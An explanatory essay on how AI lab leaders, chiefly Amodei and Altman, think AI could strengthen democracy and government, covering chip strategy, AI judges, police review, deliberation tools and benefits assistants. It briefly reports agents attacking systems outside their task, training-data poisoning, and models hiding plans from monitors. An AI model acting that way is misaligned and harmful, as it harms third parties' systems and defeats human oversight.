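# AI lab leaders on how AI could improve government and democracy

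## Amodei's argument that democracies must lead in AI

Lab leaders, the heads of the companies that build the most capable AI models, often say that AI could strengthen democracy and help governments work better. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk's companies build the Grok models. Their political views matter more than those of most chief executives, partly because governments buy their companies' products. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told the US Senate that US government agencies use Claude, the company's AI assistant. The companies also decide how their models behave. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a plain-language description of the character and values it wants the model to have, so the company's idea of good political conduct can shape Claude's answers to political questions.

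Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the most complete version of the hopeful view. It covers physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Amodei describes a world in which "everything goes right", assuming that people have dealt with the dangers, including AI systems with harmful aims of their own. He calls his predictions guesses, and he is much less sure of his ideas for government than of those for medicine.

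The predictions concern "powerful AI", a term Amodei prefers to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. He defines it as a system that outperforms a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to writing. It can do whatever a person can do from a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own. It has no body, though it can operate machines and laboratory equipment. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or in teams. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and the essay is about the five to ten years after it arrives.

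Amodei argues that how much such a system would change a field depends on what the work requires besides intelligence. Experiments take time, data can be scarce, some systems are chaotic, and people won't give up their laws and habits just because an AI has a better idea. So for each field he asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter still helps given these limits. He thinks it helps enormously in biology, but he is far more guarded about politics.

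### No natural advantage for democracy

Amodei says he sees no strong reason to think AI will inherently favor democracy and peace, as he expects it to favor health. Both sides in a human conflict can use AI, whereas a virus can't use it against doctors. If anything, he expects AI to help autocrats, because it should make propaganda and surveillance much more effective.

Amodei later explained how AI could strengthen autocracies in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. An autocrat today needs people to carry out orders, and people have limits to how cruel they will be, which AI systems would not have. AI systems could also read a country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so directly. A personal AI agent that got to know someone over years could influence that person's opinions far more effectively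 than any broadcaster.

In the 2024 essay, Amodei also writes that rising wealth and better technology tend to go with democracy, but that the trend is "very loose" and countries keep sliding back. Around the turn of the century, American policymakers believed that free trade would liberalize China as it grew richer, but it did not. Many people expected the internet to undermine dictators, above all during the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010. Amodei now finds it plausible that the internet helps authoritarian governments instead. He concludes that supporters of democracy will have to fight for a good outcome. These are serious concessions, and they weaken parts of his own argument.

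### The entente strategy

Internationally, Amodei wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms. He proposes an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organization with a long history in defense. (An entente is an understanding between friendly states.) A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, above all advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It would quickly train larger models with more computing power, and block or delay its adversaries' access to the same chips and equipment.

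The resulting lead, even a temporary one, would give the coalition military superiority as a stick and the benefits of powerful AI, such as new medicines and faster growth, as a carrot. It would share those benefits with countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would grow more isolated, until they too were better off if they stopped competing with the coalition.

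Amodei compares the carrot to "Atoms for Peace", the program President Eisenhower announced in 1953. The United States offered other countries reactors, fuel and training for civilian nuclear power, and in return they promised not to use the help for weapons. The precedent should worry supporters of the strategy, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. A model that can design medicines is also hard to confine to medicine, so a coalition that shares AI's benefits widely would have to decide whether to share what its models produce or the models themselves.

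Amodei writes that, if all goes well, the outcome could be an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival left. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had described the moment as "the end of history", meaning the end of the argument over the best form of government. Amodei hopes democracies can regain that position and this time keep it.

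The bargain looks easiest for countries that give up little by backing the coalition, such as a small state that wants vaccines and growth. The Chinese Communist Party, the adversary Amodei has most in mind, could see ending its competition with democracies as the beginning of its own removal, and no medical benefit would make up for that. Bauschard (2026) adds in *The Race to What?* that a large American lead might convince Beijing that it has limited time to act. Chinese leaders who expected the advantage to become permanent would have a reason to act against Taiwan or American AI projects before it did. Amodei's strategy requires the rival not to act during the most dangerous period, and he does not explain why it would hold back.

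### Free information inside autocracies

Suppose democracies do lead. Amodei then thinks AI might favor democracy within countries after all, and he has two reasons.

The simpler one is quality of life. He writes that better mental health, well-being and education correlate with lower support for authoritarian leaders, and that people want more say in how they live once their other needs are met. He concedes that history supports this only "to at least some extent". China again fits poorly, since hundreds of millions of people there became far better off under the same ruling party. The correlation also doesn't show which causes which. An authoritarian government that distributes a cure for cancer may well get credit for it, even if someone else invented it.

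His other reason concerns information, and specifically what philosophers and economists call common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but only when a child says so do they learn that the others see it too. Dictatorships depend on people not knowing that others share their opposition. Suppose all 100,000 people in a city despise the government, and each would protest if at least 10,000 others did. The protest still doesn't happen, because nobody can tell what the others think.

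Amodei's example of someone who knew how to close the gap is Srđa Popović, a leader of Otpor, the Serbian youth movement that helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in 2000. In one stunt, Otpor activists left a barrel with Milošević's face on it in a Belgrade shopping street, next to a stick. Passers-by lined up to hit it, and could see that the others in line opposed him too. The police had no organizer to arrest, so they took away the barrel. Amodei imagines a superhuman AI version of Popović in every citizen's pocket that "dictators are powerless to block or censor".

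The argument depends heavily on that last condition. People also expected the internet to carry free information past censors, but governments learned to filter and monitor it. Amodei replies that democracies with better AI could provide channels that autocracies lack the technical skill to block, but he doesn't explain how. Users would still have to reach an AI model in a foreign datacenter through a network their government controls, and the government can jail people for having a banned app without breaking its encryption.

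Amodei's later writing weakens this part of his argument. His January 2026 essay describes AI that detects pockets of disloyalty and stamps them out before they grow, which would prevent common knowledge from forming. He also considers a world of rival blocs, each with its own powerful AI, and expects their populations to find it very hard to overthrow their governments because ordinary people would have no comparable AI. The pocket Popović therefore works only where the regime is far behind in AI, so it depends on the entente strategy and adds little independent support to his case.

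### Whether a lead can last

In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote only that democracies "may be able to parlay" their superiority into a lasting advantage. The nuclear precedent is not encouraging, since the US monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable ones with less and less human work, could make AI different by allowing a small lead to grow. But in a footnote, Amodei wrote that he expected this to matter less than readers might imagine. He thought AI would keep getting smarter, but that the other limits he had listed would constrain its effects on the world.

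By January 2026 Amodei was warning of a "runaway advantage", in which the leader uses each generation of AI to design the next and nobody catches up. This gives a reason, missing from his earlier argument, why a lead might last, and it makes the consequences of losing worse.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead over China in AI research at only a few months. The American advantage in computing power is much larger, at about nine to one. More computing power lets a lab run more experiments in parallel, but research speeds up less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of its computing advantage. A country with more chips can also run more copies of its models, so even if American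 and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces.

This argument assumes that rivals can't copy the leading models. A rival can steal a model's files, or it can use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight by such means. In July 2026 Anthropic urged tighter export controls and said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Two months earlier, the company had published a paper with two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, the United States and its allies close the loopholes in chip controls, deter distillation and hold a lead of 12 to 24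 months. The lead Anthropic hopes for could be very valuable, but it falls far short of an eternal 1991.

It is also unclear what kind of lead democracies would need. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model for mathematics while another uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, and that drones need minerals and assembly lines as well as software. A lead matters militarily when it gives one side a specific capability that the other cannot counter.

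### Tegmark's objection

Within days of Amodei's essay, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who works on AI safety, attacked the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He objected to the phrase "scaling quickly", which he took to mean racing to build AGI. If the West races, he argued, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose if either builds AGI. He argues that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner would own a system that does not obey its owner, and the result would be an "eternal 1984" with a Big Brother who isn't human.

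The disagreement depends on how two dangers compare. If racing lowers the chance that an autocracy gets controllable AI first by *a*, and raises the chance that nobody controls the result by *c*, then racing is justified only if *a* times the harm of an AI-backed dictatorship is greater than *c* times the harm of losing control. Tegmark thinks *c* is very large. Amodei's 2024 essay doesn't estimate it, since the essay's premise is that everything goes right. That premise is harmless in most of the essay, but it hides the problem here because whether things go right depends partly on how fast the coalition scales.

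Tegmark's proposal is less convincing than his criticism. He wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with "tool AI", defined as AI that people can control, and to hold back AGI until its makers can show in numbers that it is safe, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. Each country would adopt such rules out of self-interest, and the United States and China would then press everyone else to follow. But a surveillance system that does exactly what the police ask would count as tool AI, so the proposal addresses loss of control but not Amodei's fear about autocracy.

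The best reply to Tegmark is in Amodei's January 2026 essay. He calls stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped. He thinks a modest slowdown is possible, though. Democracies can set autocracies back a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, which he regards as the greatest bottleneck. That gives democracies a "buffer" they can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully while still finishing first. Denying chips to autocracies does not require democracies to scale quickly.

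The reply works if the chip controls hold and democracies use the buffer for safety. American companies are also racing one another, and chip controls don't stop that. Amodei wanted a common legal framework to handle the race between companies, but he admitted that US policymakers had largely rejected even the simple measures.

### From scaling quickly to slowing down

Much of the strategy has stayed the same. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that democracies should not sell chips, chipmaking tools or datacenters to the Chinese Communist Party, and compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He still wanted a coalition with "predominance in powerful AI", able to defend itself and contain autocracies, though he now wrote more about the danger that democracies would misuse the same tools. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he again called for a coalition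 that shares supply chains and shuts out adversaries, and The Decoder likened it to a Cold War playbook.

In September 2026, Amodei dropped the word "quickly" from his argument. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

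Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favorably, but objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, partly addresses that complaint by outlining legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

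That last item is in tension with the older argument. The runaway advantage was the best reason to think a democratic lead could become permanent, and Amodei now wants the law to restrain the process that would produce that advantage.

As Bauschard reports the September essay, Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. He also says that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. If the research lead is only a few months, it is too short to allow that much extra time. Parrack thinks the computing advantage can make up the difference, because American labs could use twice as much computing power for research as China does, still extend their lead, and put the rest into safety, security and everyday use. This is a reasonable case that democracies can slow down and still lead, but it fails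 if chips get past the export controls or models leak out of the labs.

Otherwise the time has to come from an agreement with China. In November Amodei still ruled out a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, and asked the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". This is awkward because the United States would be asking China to cooperate while trying to cut off its access to chips. The Toda Peace Institute argues that the dangers Amodei describes are too large for a coalition of democracies to govern, and wants the United Nations to help verify and restrict the most dangerous systems. The White House has taken a smaller step, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded.

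## How AI would improve courts, public services and public debate

Amodei's writing on governance is mostly about the contest with autocracies, but he also asks how AI could improve existing democracies. People in a democracy are supposed to receive equal treatment under the law, but they don't always get it. Amodei suggests four uses of AI: helping judges, monitoring courts and police for violations of rights, helping citizens find common ground, and providing an assistant that gets people everything the government owes them. He calls these ideas "somewhat vague" and says they may be "unrealistically utopian". Researchers and governments have since tried versions of most of them, usually with models much weaker than the powerful AI he has in mind.

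### Aids for judges

Laws use phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment" because nobody can list every cruel punishment in advance. People have to interpret these phrases, and their prejudices and moods affect how they do it. Ordinary software has no moods, but it can't interpret such phrases. Amodei thinks AI is the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". A judge would give the system the facts, the arguments and the law, and get back a suggested ruling or a draft with reasons.

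In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy swayed the judges more than precedent did. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had. When the researchers told it to take sympathy into account, it acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

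One could count this in the model's favor, since a war criminal's appealing life story arguably shouldn't affect an appeal. Posner and Saran count it against the model. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, they suggest that experienced judges depart from rules because rules sometimes give unjust results. The experiment can't settle which reading is right, because nobody knows the right answer to the appeal and so can't tell whether departing from the rules shows wisdom or favoritism.

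The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described another experiment. Human judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes. Posner asked the audience whether they would want law students, who also apply rules rigidly, to be judges. For this task, one could reasonably answer yes.

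Sentencing leaves more room for judgment. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. They were also closer to the judges' average than the individual judges' sentences were, which the paper counts as greater accuracy. But a model that returned the average every time would get a perfect score on this measure, even if the judges as a group were too harsh.

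Models are also less consistent than they look. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) shows that changing the format of a question about a legal text can lead a model to a very different conclusion. That is a serious weakness in court, where each side's lawyers will phrase the question to suit their client.

Some evidence suggests that removing human inconsistency helps. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, discusses a 2018 bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a model to predict judges' decisions. Following its predictions would have led to less crime than the judges' actual decisions did, because the model applied the judges' usual standard without day-to-day distractions. The review also covers a risk score for defendants awaiting trial that did worse than judges and would have led to cash bail too often.

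The largest trial in working courts took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built from OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 128,000 court rulings and cites the passages it uses. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. 1,197 judges got the chatbot and were trained to use it, 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course. Judges trained to use the chatbot sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who got the chatbot and the general course. In a district where about a fifth of the judges had the chatbot and the training, courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. The rate of appeals did not go up.

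The size of the effect is a little hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges raised a district's output by 6.3%, each of them closed roughly 30% more cases by using a chatbot once or twice a week. Mehmood and colleagues also don't yet know how often higher courts will reverse the new rulings, because reversals take years. They checked written opinions for biased language about women and religion and found little change, but they did not test whether judges treated similar defendants more alike. The trial supports using AI as a research and drafting aid, but provides little evidence on whether it will make courts more impartial, as Amodei hopes.

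### Consistency and impartiality

Amodei wants judging to be both consistent and impartial. Consistent judging gives the same answer whenever the same case comes up, while impartial judging doesn't favor one kind of person over another. A system can be consistent without being impartial.

In an invented example, 1,000 defendants, 800 from a majority group and 200 from a minority, come up for bail, and all of them should go free. A hundred judges hear ten cases each, and each judge wrongly jails one person. One judge is hard on young men, another on anyone who arrives late, but overall these quirks affect both groups at the same rate. The judges wrongly jail 100 people, 80 from the majority and 20 from the minority.

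Suppose one model now decides all 1,000 cases. It wrongly jails 50 people and gives the same answer every time someone reruns a case, but all 50 belong to the minority. The court makes half as many mistakes as before, yet a minority defendant's chance of being wrongly jailed rises from 10% to 25%.

Appeals would work less well too. If the judges' quirks are independent, a second judge would free about nine in ten of the people the first one wrongly jailed. Running the model again would free nobody, and an appeal judge who relied on it might not do much better. An appeal therefore needs someone who reexamines the facts, and the defendant needs to know which facts the model used. Even then, each defendant sees only one case, so appeals alone may never reveal the pattern. An audit has to compare error rates between groups, because the model would look better on overall accuracy alone, at 95%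 against the judges' 90%.

Real judges often share prejudices, so their errors don't cancel out this neatly, and models can learn those prejudices from them. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed details that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or the judge's age. They tested 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions of the case facts. With randomness set to zero, 14 of 15 models showed significant bias. Where a defendant's sex affected the sentence, women generally got lighter ones, and where household registration did, rural defendants got heavier ones. Both patterns match earlier research on human courts. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones tended to be more biased, as one would expect if they were learning the courts' habits along with the law.

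Most of these models were small or medium-sized, and the sentences they gave differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so no court should have considered using them. But newer models in the sample were no less biased than older ones. The models in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) gave less weight to prestige than people do, but were more likely than people to judge someone favorably for being a victim.

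*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) surveyed 500 people and 26 models about 25 situations in which the law may depend on what is "reasonable". The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but clustered much more tightly, and they leaned toward governments and companies. Asked how long the government may reasonably detain an immigrant before deportation, people gave a median answer of 10 days and the models 90. Asked how long an employer may bar a former worker from joining a competitor, people answered 6 months and the models 12.

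The models may have answered 90 days because they recalled US immigration law, which sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order, rather than because of a bias toward the government. Even so, they would have answered a question about what is reasonable with what a statute allows. Courts often use "reasonable" because they want the community's judgment. Patel and colleagues asked for numbers without giving any facts about a case, so a model with a full case file might do better.

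Amodei responds to worries about hidden bias by arguing that people can inspect an AI system in ways they can't inspect a judge. They could look for bias by studying how the system was trained and by using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Hu and colleagues, for example, could rerun a case with only the defendant's sex changed, which nobody can do with a human judge. A developer who finds a bias can also try to fix it in every court at once. But auditors would have to work out which groups to test, vary the wording of the questions, repeat the tests after every update and look for tampering. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* cited research by Google scientists in which spending $60 on expired web domains was enough to plant a false fact in a model's training data.

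### Watching courts and police

Amodei also wants AI to monitor courts and police for violations of fundamental rights, "making constitutions more self-enforcing". Today, somebody has to notice a violation and then persuade a court to act on it. AI could make violations much easier to notice. Police body cameras, for instance, record far more video than anyone has time to watch. Software can search the footage for insults, threats or unexplained force and send those clips to a supervisor. Truleo, an American company, already sells such a product.

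*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports randomized trials of AI review in two large US police agencies and describes the results as "mixed but positive". According to *From Weapons to Events* (2026), two other US departments routinely used AI to analyze body-camera audio without anyone assessing its accuracy. In one randomized trial of the cameras themselves, officers were about half as likely to use force on shifts with cameras, but a systematic review found that the effects varied across studies.

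The software will miss some misconduct and flag some innocent behavior. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) adds that bad officers may learn which behaviors it flags and avoid them, or turn off the camera, while their chiefs take the clean reports as a sign of good conduct.

It is also unclear whose standard the software should apply. In *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to rate how respectful officers and drivers were in some of about 1,000 traffic stops recorded by body cameras in Los Angeles. Some raters had worked in law enforcement, two had been arrested or jailed, and the rest had neither background. This background was the only characteristic that significantly predicted their ratings; race, age and gender did not. With only two raters who had been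 arrested or jailed, the study provides little evidence about that group. Software that scores respect has to adopt somebody's idea of it, and a police department that buys the software would probably choose its own. Clearer rights, such as the right to see a lawyer, should be easier to check.

Courts may resist being monitored as much as police do. In 2019, France made it a crime to use judges' names to analyze or predict how they rule. Amodei doesn't say who would receive the AI's reports, which matters because a supervisor can ignore a flagged clip, whereas a defense lawyer could take it to court. The proposal also needs strict limits on what else the system may search for, because software that can find an abusive officer in thousands of hours of video could also be used to find protesters.

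### Finding common ground

Amodei's third idea is that AI could gather citizens' opinions and help them reach agreement. The best evidence is the Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024). Google DeepMind researchers named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who thought legitimate political decisions come from free and equal discussion. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them and puts forward the one it expects to do best. The members then criticize that statement, and the system revises it.

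In a study of 5,734 people, participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is modestly above the 50% that would mean no preference, but an AI mediator can serve thousands of groups at once. Groups were also less divided after using the AI, whereas groups whose members only shared their opinions were not. The AI stated the majority's view better than human mediators did, but was no better at including the minority's.

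The system's main weakness may be that its designers trained it to maximize approval, since people can approve of a statement because it is vague. A group can agree that the health service needs "sustainable funding" without agreeing to raise anyone's taxes. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. If people become more tolerant by working out a compromise, they may miss that benefit when a machine writes it for them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well such tools perform.

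Anthropic tried gathering opinions on a larger scale in 2023, through an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. The participants answered on Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on other people's. Polis groups participants by how they vote, so organizers can look for statements that every group supports, not just the largest one. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

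The organizers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, and Anthropic trained a small model on it. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution at the time, but the public's version emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. The experiment was small, but it shows that a model can be trained on ordinary people's views without becoming less capable.

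The organizers still decided who to recruit, removed some statements, merged similar ones and reworded the results for training. Each of these choices could change the outcome. Whether a company has to follow the public's input is a separate problem. In a bigger exercise in 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on ideas for the area's future, and Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to summarize them. The participants volunteered, so their agreement may not extend to residents who didn't take part.

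### Claiming what the government owes

Amodei's last proposal is an AI whose job is "to give you everything you're legally entitled to". Someone who had just lost a job, for example, would describe their situation, and the assistant would work out which benefits applied, explain the rules and help with the forms. Amodei thinks that bad experiences with tax offices and benefit agencies are a major source of cynicism about government, and that a more capable state would therefore also strengthen respect for democracy. This is the most practical of his four ideas, because whether someone qualifies for a benefit usually has a correct answer that others can check.

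Early government chatbots did not always give correct answers. In 2023, Britain's Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat, which uses official guidance to answer questions. Nearly 70% of users found its answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, but it was less accurate than the service wanted for official advice. Some users played down the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. New York City launched a chatbot for business owners the same year. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site, reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city, which left the chatbot online.

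Today's models are far more capable, so these failures are weak evidence of how accurate a new assistant would be, but they show which errors would be hard to catch. If an assistant wrongly tells a widow that she doesn't qualify for a pension, she may never apply, and then she has no refusal to appeal. To catch such errors, an agency would have to test the assistant on cases with known answers and follow up with people who asked about a benefit but didn't claim it.

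Better AI also can't make up for a government that wants the wrong thing. From 2015 to 2019 Australia ran Robodebt, a program to recover welfare overpayments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits. The program would average the year's A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight and treat the person as having hidden income. The person then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

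Under Robodebt, the government used simple arithmetic to raise unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The software applied the same calculation to everyone, which consistently hurt people with irregular work. A capable AI could have spotted the mistake, but that would have helped only if someone in charge had been willing to listen. An AI assistant with access to a person's income and benefit records could serve that person or help the treasury cut payments. Amodei clearly means the former, so the law would have to give the assistant a duty to the user, much as a lawyer has to a client.

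Many people don't claim benefits they qualify for, so using AI to help them would also cost governments money. A government short of cash may prefer to leave its forms confusing. Savings elsewhere could cover some of the cost. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT saved Pakistan's courts at least $10 for every dollar spent, based on what extra judges would have cost. But they measured how many cases the courts resolved, not whether citizens trusted the courts more. Amodei's suggestion that better services would lead to greater respect for democracy is plausible, but these trials did not test it.

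### The limits Amodei sets

Amodei describes AI as an aid that works alongside people, and says he is "not suggesting that we literally replace judges with AI systems". It is hard to say how long AI would remain only an aid once judges came to rely on it.

He also doubts that AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the question of whether a central planner could ever know enough to run an economy without markets. Even if it could, he doesn't think governments will or should turn their economic policy over to it. Yet he suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match or beat the growth of about 10% a year that several East Asian economies achieved in the late twentieth century. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20% a year, half of it from "AI-enabled economic decisions".

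The two passages are easier to reconcile if he means that AI would advise on a few important choices. He says East Asian planners succeeded through a few key policies, such as promoting exports, rather than by trying to direct the whole economy. He also says poor countries must be free to decide whether to use such systems. But economic policy includes taxes and interest rates, which finance ministers and central bankers set. The extra growth would come only if governments followed the AI's advice most of the time, which seems to be more deference than his stated limit allows.

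## What other lab leaders propose, and the dispute over handing decisions to AI

Amodei puts most of his hope in democratic governments that lead in AI and use it to treat their citizens better. Sam Altman puts more hope in individuals, arguing that if nearly everyone has a capable AI, a few companies or governments will find it much harder to use the technology to rule everyone else.

### Altman's case for wide access

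Parts of the idea date from a 2023 statement by Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It dealt with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI. They wanted an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to inspect the most advanced AI systems and restrict their use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, the public would set the limits and goals of such systems democratically, and users would have "a lot of control" within those limits. The three thought superintelligence was practically inevitable, because stopping it would take something like a "global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

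By 2026 the plan centered on access. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes one future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and another in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". He wants the second, with general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. He adds that democratic processes, not labs alone, should settle key decisions about AI. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, he and OpenAI's chief scientist promise "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They also reject "entirely automating everything" and say that people's long-term role will be to decide what is worth doing.

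In August, Altman told a podcaster that people should "deeply control the future", and worried that those most frightened of rogue AI would trade away too much liberty for safety. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) took this as a reference to Amodei. In September, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Altman saw a "narrow middle path" between people losing control of AI and one person, company or country using it to dominate everyone else. The path is narrow because the first danger is easier to manage with a few closely watched developers, while the second is easier to manage with many independent ones.

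### Whether access gives people power

A billionaire with a million copies of an AI still has only one vote, but other kinds of political influence grow with effort. Suppose a city asks for comments on a plan to rezone a neighborhood. In the past, 10,000 residents faced a developer who could afford five lawyers. Now each resident has a personal AI, but the developer rents enough computing power to run 100,000 agents, which research every council member, write letters and prepare lawsuits. The residents can each do more than before, but together they have less influence relative to the developer.

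Access to AI helps most where people lacked skill or money. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could use AI to contest an eviction, even if the landlord uses it too, because the court hears both sides and a good argument may be enough. This would give the tenant more power, and it resembles Amodei's idea of an assistant that gets people what the government owes them.

But people who rent a model don't control it. OpenAI decides what its models will refuse to do, can change them overnight and runs them on computers it owns or rents. Someone who used ChatGPT to organize a campaign against OpenAI would be relying on the company's tolerance. Wheatley notes that OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, although in 2025 it released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models make users more independent because the company can't take them back, but that includes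 users who are terrorists, and running a large model still requires a lot of computing power. In *Our principles*, Altman accepts that there may be periods when OpenAI has to trade "some empowerment for more resilience", and OpenAI would presumably decide when such a period had begun.

Access can make people more capable without giving them any say over the technology. Altman relies on the democratic processes for that, but he has explained them much less fully. One concrete version is the citizens' assembly that the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the labs and national governments. Independence would protect the assembly from pressure, but the assembly would still need governments or labs to carry out its decisions.

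On November 30, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the goal of empowering people is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. Labs would agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, though it can make that promise only for itself. This is a marked change from 2023, when Altman thought superintelligence was almost impossible to stop.

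OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words or word pieces. OpenAI also says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Perplexity doesn't measure that, because two models could predict text equally well even if one were much better at hiding its plans.

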